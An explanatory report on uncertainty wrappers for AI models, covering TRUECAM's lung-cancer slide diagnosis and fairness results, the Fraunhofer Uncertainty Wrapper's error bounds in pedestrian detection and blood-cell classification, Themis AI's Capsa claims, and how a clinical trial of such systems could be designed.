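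A laboratory may submit the wrong slide. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues collected 698 slides of bladder, adrenal, uterine and eye tumours, for which neither lung diagnosis can be right. When half of the patients had such tumours, coverage fell to 47.8%, against a target of 95%.

TRUECAM checks each slide before diagnosing it. With Inception-v3, the check separated lung cancers from other tumours with an AUROC of 0.949, up from 0.876 for the original network. But at a threshold that caught 99% of the other tumours, it also rejected 39% of the lung cancers. TRUECAM can instead use a looser threshold and compensate by referring more patients. This kept coverage near 95% over a wide range of mixtures of lung cancers and other tumours.

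The best score for this check depends on the base network. For Inception-v3, the class probabilities worked better than the SNGP's uncertainty estimate. For CONCH, the uncertainty estimate reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.750 for the class probabilities. A hospital would need to compare both scores on its own out-of-scope slides.

### Results by sex and race

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. The table shows how much smaller the gap was with TRUECAM than with the original Inception-v3. The accuracy figures are for diagnoses without refusals, and the set sizes are for a 90% target.

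| Gap | TCGA | CPTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race | 38.1% smaller | 78.3% smaller |
| Average set size by race | 42.2% smaller | 27.4% smaller |
| Average set size by sex | 51.6% smaller | 73.0% smaller |

The preprint reports that the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed where it had been relatively large and otherwise stayed about the same. When every set contains one or two diagnoses and the system refers patients whose set contains two, a gap in average set size means that the referral rates differ. For example, if the averages are 1.10 for men and 1.25 for women, the system refers 10% of men and 25% of women. The narrower gaps are encouraging because refusing uncertain cases can widen disparities.

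The groups are small, though. TCGA has 678 white patients, 98 in a combined category of "others" and 165 with no recorded race. The accuracy test used 189 patients at a time, about 20 of whom would be "others", so one extra error would change that group's accuracy by about five percentage points. For UNI and CONCH, the preprint describes the results as fairer or comparable "in most cases". PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's announcement, makes the stronger claim that wrapped models "consistently outperformed" unwrapped ones in fairness, but gives no figures.

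PolyU also reports tests on breast, brain and kidney cancers and on a 46-class task, beyond the two lung cancers in the preprint. It describes the evidence as computational experiments. Neither university's announcement mentions a prospective test, which would run the system on new patients as they arrived. Zhang and colleagues say in the preprint that they did not test TRUECAM with pathologists in the loop and that trials are needed before clinical use.

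### The Uncertainty Wrapper

Michael Kläs and colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany developed the Uncertainty Wrapper, which needs no access to a model's internals. It estimates the risk of error from the conditions in which the model is working. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a version for a camera that detects pedestrians.

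The wrapper first collects facts about the quality of the input, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to the pedestrian. A decision tree then sorts cases by these facts, for example first by whether it is raining and then by whether the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, a group of cases with similar error rates. An engineer can read the path to see why the wrapper rated a case as risky.

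To estimate each leaf's error rate, the engineer runs the model on separate labelled examples. The wrapper reports an upper bound, because a small sample can contain few errors by luck. Suppose a leaf receives 300 examples and the model makes no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

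(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The wrapper therefore reports a risk of about 1%. With three errors in 300 examples, the observed rate would be 1% and the bound about 2.6%. With no errors in only 50 examples, the bound would be 5.8%.

A second model estimates the probability that someone is using the system outside its intended scope, for example by comparing a car's GPS position with the region for which engineers tested it. If every answer outside the scope counts as wrong, a 5% probability of out-of-scope use and a leaf bound of 1% give a total risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%.

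The bound assumes that the examples are independent, but 300 video frames of the same pedestrian are much weaker evidence than frames of 300 different pedestrians. The tree's risk estimate could also jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps in a driving simulator. Averaging many trees looked most promising, but it took more computation and made the estimates harder to interpret.

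### A study of blood cells

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to flow cytometry, which identifies blood cells by how they scatter laser light and how brightly their stained markers glow. Experts usually plot these signals and draw boundaries around each type of cell by hand. The researchers trained four small networks to recognise lymphocytes (white blood cells) and three subtypes: B cells, T cells and natural killer cells.

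The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements each. The researchers used 33 donors for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing, and set the bounds at 99% confidence. The decision tree's inputs were the brightness of the markers, the density of similar measurements in the sample and the share of neighbouring cells with the same predicted type.

The Brier score here measures how closely the predicted risk of an error matched the actual errors. A wrapper that gave every cell the same risk, equal to the overall error rate, would score 0.00468 for lymphocytes and 0.00656 for natural killer cells. The best versions scored 0.00255 (46% lower) and 0.00429 (35% lower). The extra factors brought no improvement for B and T cells, on which the networks were already very accurate.

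For natural killer cells, the version with the best Brier score had an overconfidence (the part of the score due to underestimated risks) of 0.00024, compared with 0.00010 for a version whose Brier score was only 2% worse. The second version may therefore be the better choice for a wrapper meant to supply safe upper bounds. The study doesn't compare the wrapper with the networks' own probabilities, so it doesn't show which gives better warnings.

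Doctors need the share of each cell type in a sample, so the wrapper also adds up the risks. If a network labels 1,000 cells as lymphocytes with a risk of 1% each, and 9,000 as other cells with a risk of 0.5% each, the number of lymphocytes lies between 990 and 1,045.

Three samples with doubtful counts of natural killer cells show how an expert might use the wrapper's ranges. In the first, the network was right and the hand-drawn boundary was wrong. In the second, two groups of cells overlapped so much that only different markers or a new blood sample could have separated them. In the third, the network was wrong and the true share lay outside the wrapper's range. Jöckel and colleagues say that the ranges tended to be wider on the side of the true value and commonly included it, but don't report how often.

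The researchers suggest that the failure may have occurred because cells from the same donor aren't independent. The calibration set has 2.3 million measurements but only 33 donors. Even if none of the 33 had an unusual sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of donors who do would be 8.7%. Since all the donors were healthy, the study doesn't show how the wrapper would perform on blood from people with immune disorders. The researchers didn't build a scope model, which could have flagged such samples, because all their samples were within the intended scope.

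### Themis AI's reported uses

MIT News reports that Themis AI has helped telecoms companies with network planning and automation, and has helped oil and gas companies interpret seismic images. It also reports that many of the company's customers are building language models, which can use Capsa to estimate the uncertainty of each answer. The article includes no error rates, comparisons or customer names for these projects, and Themis AI doesn't appear to have published measurements from the telecoms or seismic work.

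The claims about drug discovery concern what Capsa could do. Amini says Capsa can show whether a prediction about a drug candidate has support in the training data or is mostly speculation. The founders' 2021 research on drug candidates predates Capsa's release, and the article gives no results from that research. Yang and colleagues' test on language models used public question sets, not a customer's documents or users.

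Themis AI was also talking with chip makers about small models that run on phones and forward uncertain tasks to a server. The benefit would be easy to measure. Suppose a phone's model would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and it forwards 20 questions, including 10 of those errors, to a server model with a 5% error rate. The server would get about one of the 20 wrong, leaving about 11 errors in total. Forwarding 20 questions at random would leave about 17. A company could publish such a comparison without revealing its customers' data.

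### Whether users decide better

Unlike most laboratory tests, the two medical studies show how many patients a system would pass back to doctors, what happens when someone submits the wrong kind of slide, and how a warning can point to a mistake in the human label. But in both, researchers applied the wrapper to existing data, and no doctor used its scores to make a decision about a patient.

Reducing a model's errors may not reduce the errors that a doctor and the model make together. At the 95% target, TRUECAM reduced the errors for 89 patients from 14 to nearly 4. A pathologist who would misdiagnose three of these patients when working alone would do worse by accepting all of TRUECAM's definite answers, even before counting mistakes on the referred cases. The pathologist might correct some of the errors or check less carefully because the system seemed certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge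 that pathologists may accept or override its answers and that the effect on patients is unknown.

Researchers could first run the wrapper on every new patient at several hospitals and record its errors and refusals without showing them to doctors. A trial could then measure the effect on decisions by randomly assigning cases to two groups. Doctors would see the model's diagnosis for every case, but the risk score for only one group. For a third group, they could see the model's ordinary confidence, to test whether the wrapper adds anything to it. The trial would need reliable diagnoses from an independent panel, and it should record wrong diagnoses, the time spent on each case and how often doctors reject a correct answer.

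If the score halved the rate of wrong diagnoses from 4% to 2%, such a trial would need about 1,140 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
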